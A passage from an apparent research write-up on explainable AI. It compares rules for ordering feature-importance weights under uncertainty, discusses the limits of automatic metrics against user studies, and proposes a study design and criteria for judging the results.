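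The plain order can leave out pairs too, starting with those whose weights are closest, so this is the fair baseline. The table keeps the magnitude order in both columns and assumes that A's true weight is 0.12:

| Pairs reported | Errors when the least certain pairs go first | Errors when the smallest gaps go first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 of 6 | 20% | 40% |
| 4 of 6 | 0% | 25% |
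| 3 of 6 | 0% | 33% |

The intervals help here because the weights of A and C are fairly far apart but their order is uncertain, while those of B and C are closer but their order is more certain. If A's true weight is 0.30, neither method makes any errors. This use of the intervals never changes the order, so a rule could fail the sorting test and still help decide which comparisons to report.

### Measuring the effect on readers

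Automatic scores are a poor substitute for tests with people. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that common metrics for counterfactual explanations corresponded only weakly to people's ratings, and combining several metrics did not reliably help. Ratings are also imperfect, because people may like a chart that misleads them.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) measures performance instead. Participants study some of a model's predictions with their explanations, then predict what the model will do in new cases without seeing explanations. The score is their accuracy divided by that of people who never had explanations, so 72% with explanations and 60% without gives 1.2. Hiding the explanations in the second stage prevents people from reading the prediction off the chart.

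To compare sorting rules, a study should show each group the same features, weights and bar design in a different order. Participants could then say which of two features matters more to the model, or answer "cannot tell", and their answers would be scored against the reference weights. Some pairs should be near-ties, and others should have an uncertain feature at the top. In a second task, participants could choose which feature an applicant should change first, scored by the actual change in the model's prediction. To detect a rise from 60% to 70% correct with 80% probability, a study needs about 350 independent answers per group.

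### Results that would count for and against

The clearest support for uncertainty-aware sorting would be a rule that, with the same amount of computation, agrees better with held-out runs than sorting by mean weight does and is at least as faithful to the model. The advantage should be largest when interval widths differ a lot between features, and it should disappear when the tester shuffles the widths among features. It should also hold for several datasets and both replacement values.

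If an uncertainty-aware rule beats a single run but not the mean of the same runs, that would suggest the gain comes from averaging. Higher stability with lower fidelity would count against the rule for anyone explaining a deployed model. If the advantage exists only with few samples, the choice depends on whether drawing more is practical, since that would achieve the same thing without a new sorting rule. If the rule helps only with uncertainty from refitting the model, that would support using it to describe a training procedure, but not to tell an applicant why a particular model refused a loan. If readers answer questions no more accurately with the new order, a higher tau doesn't help them, though the order may still help a developer who selects features automatically.
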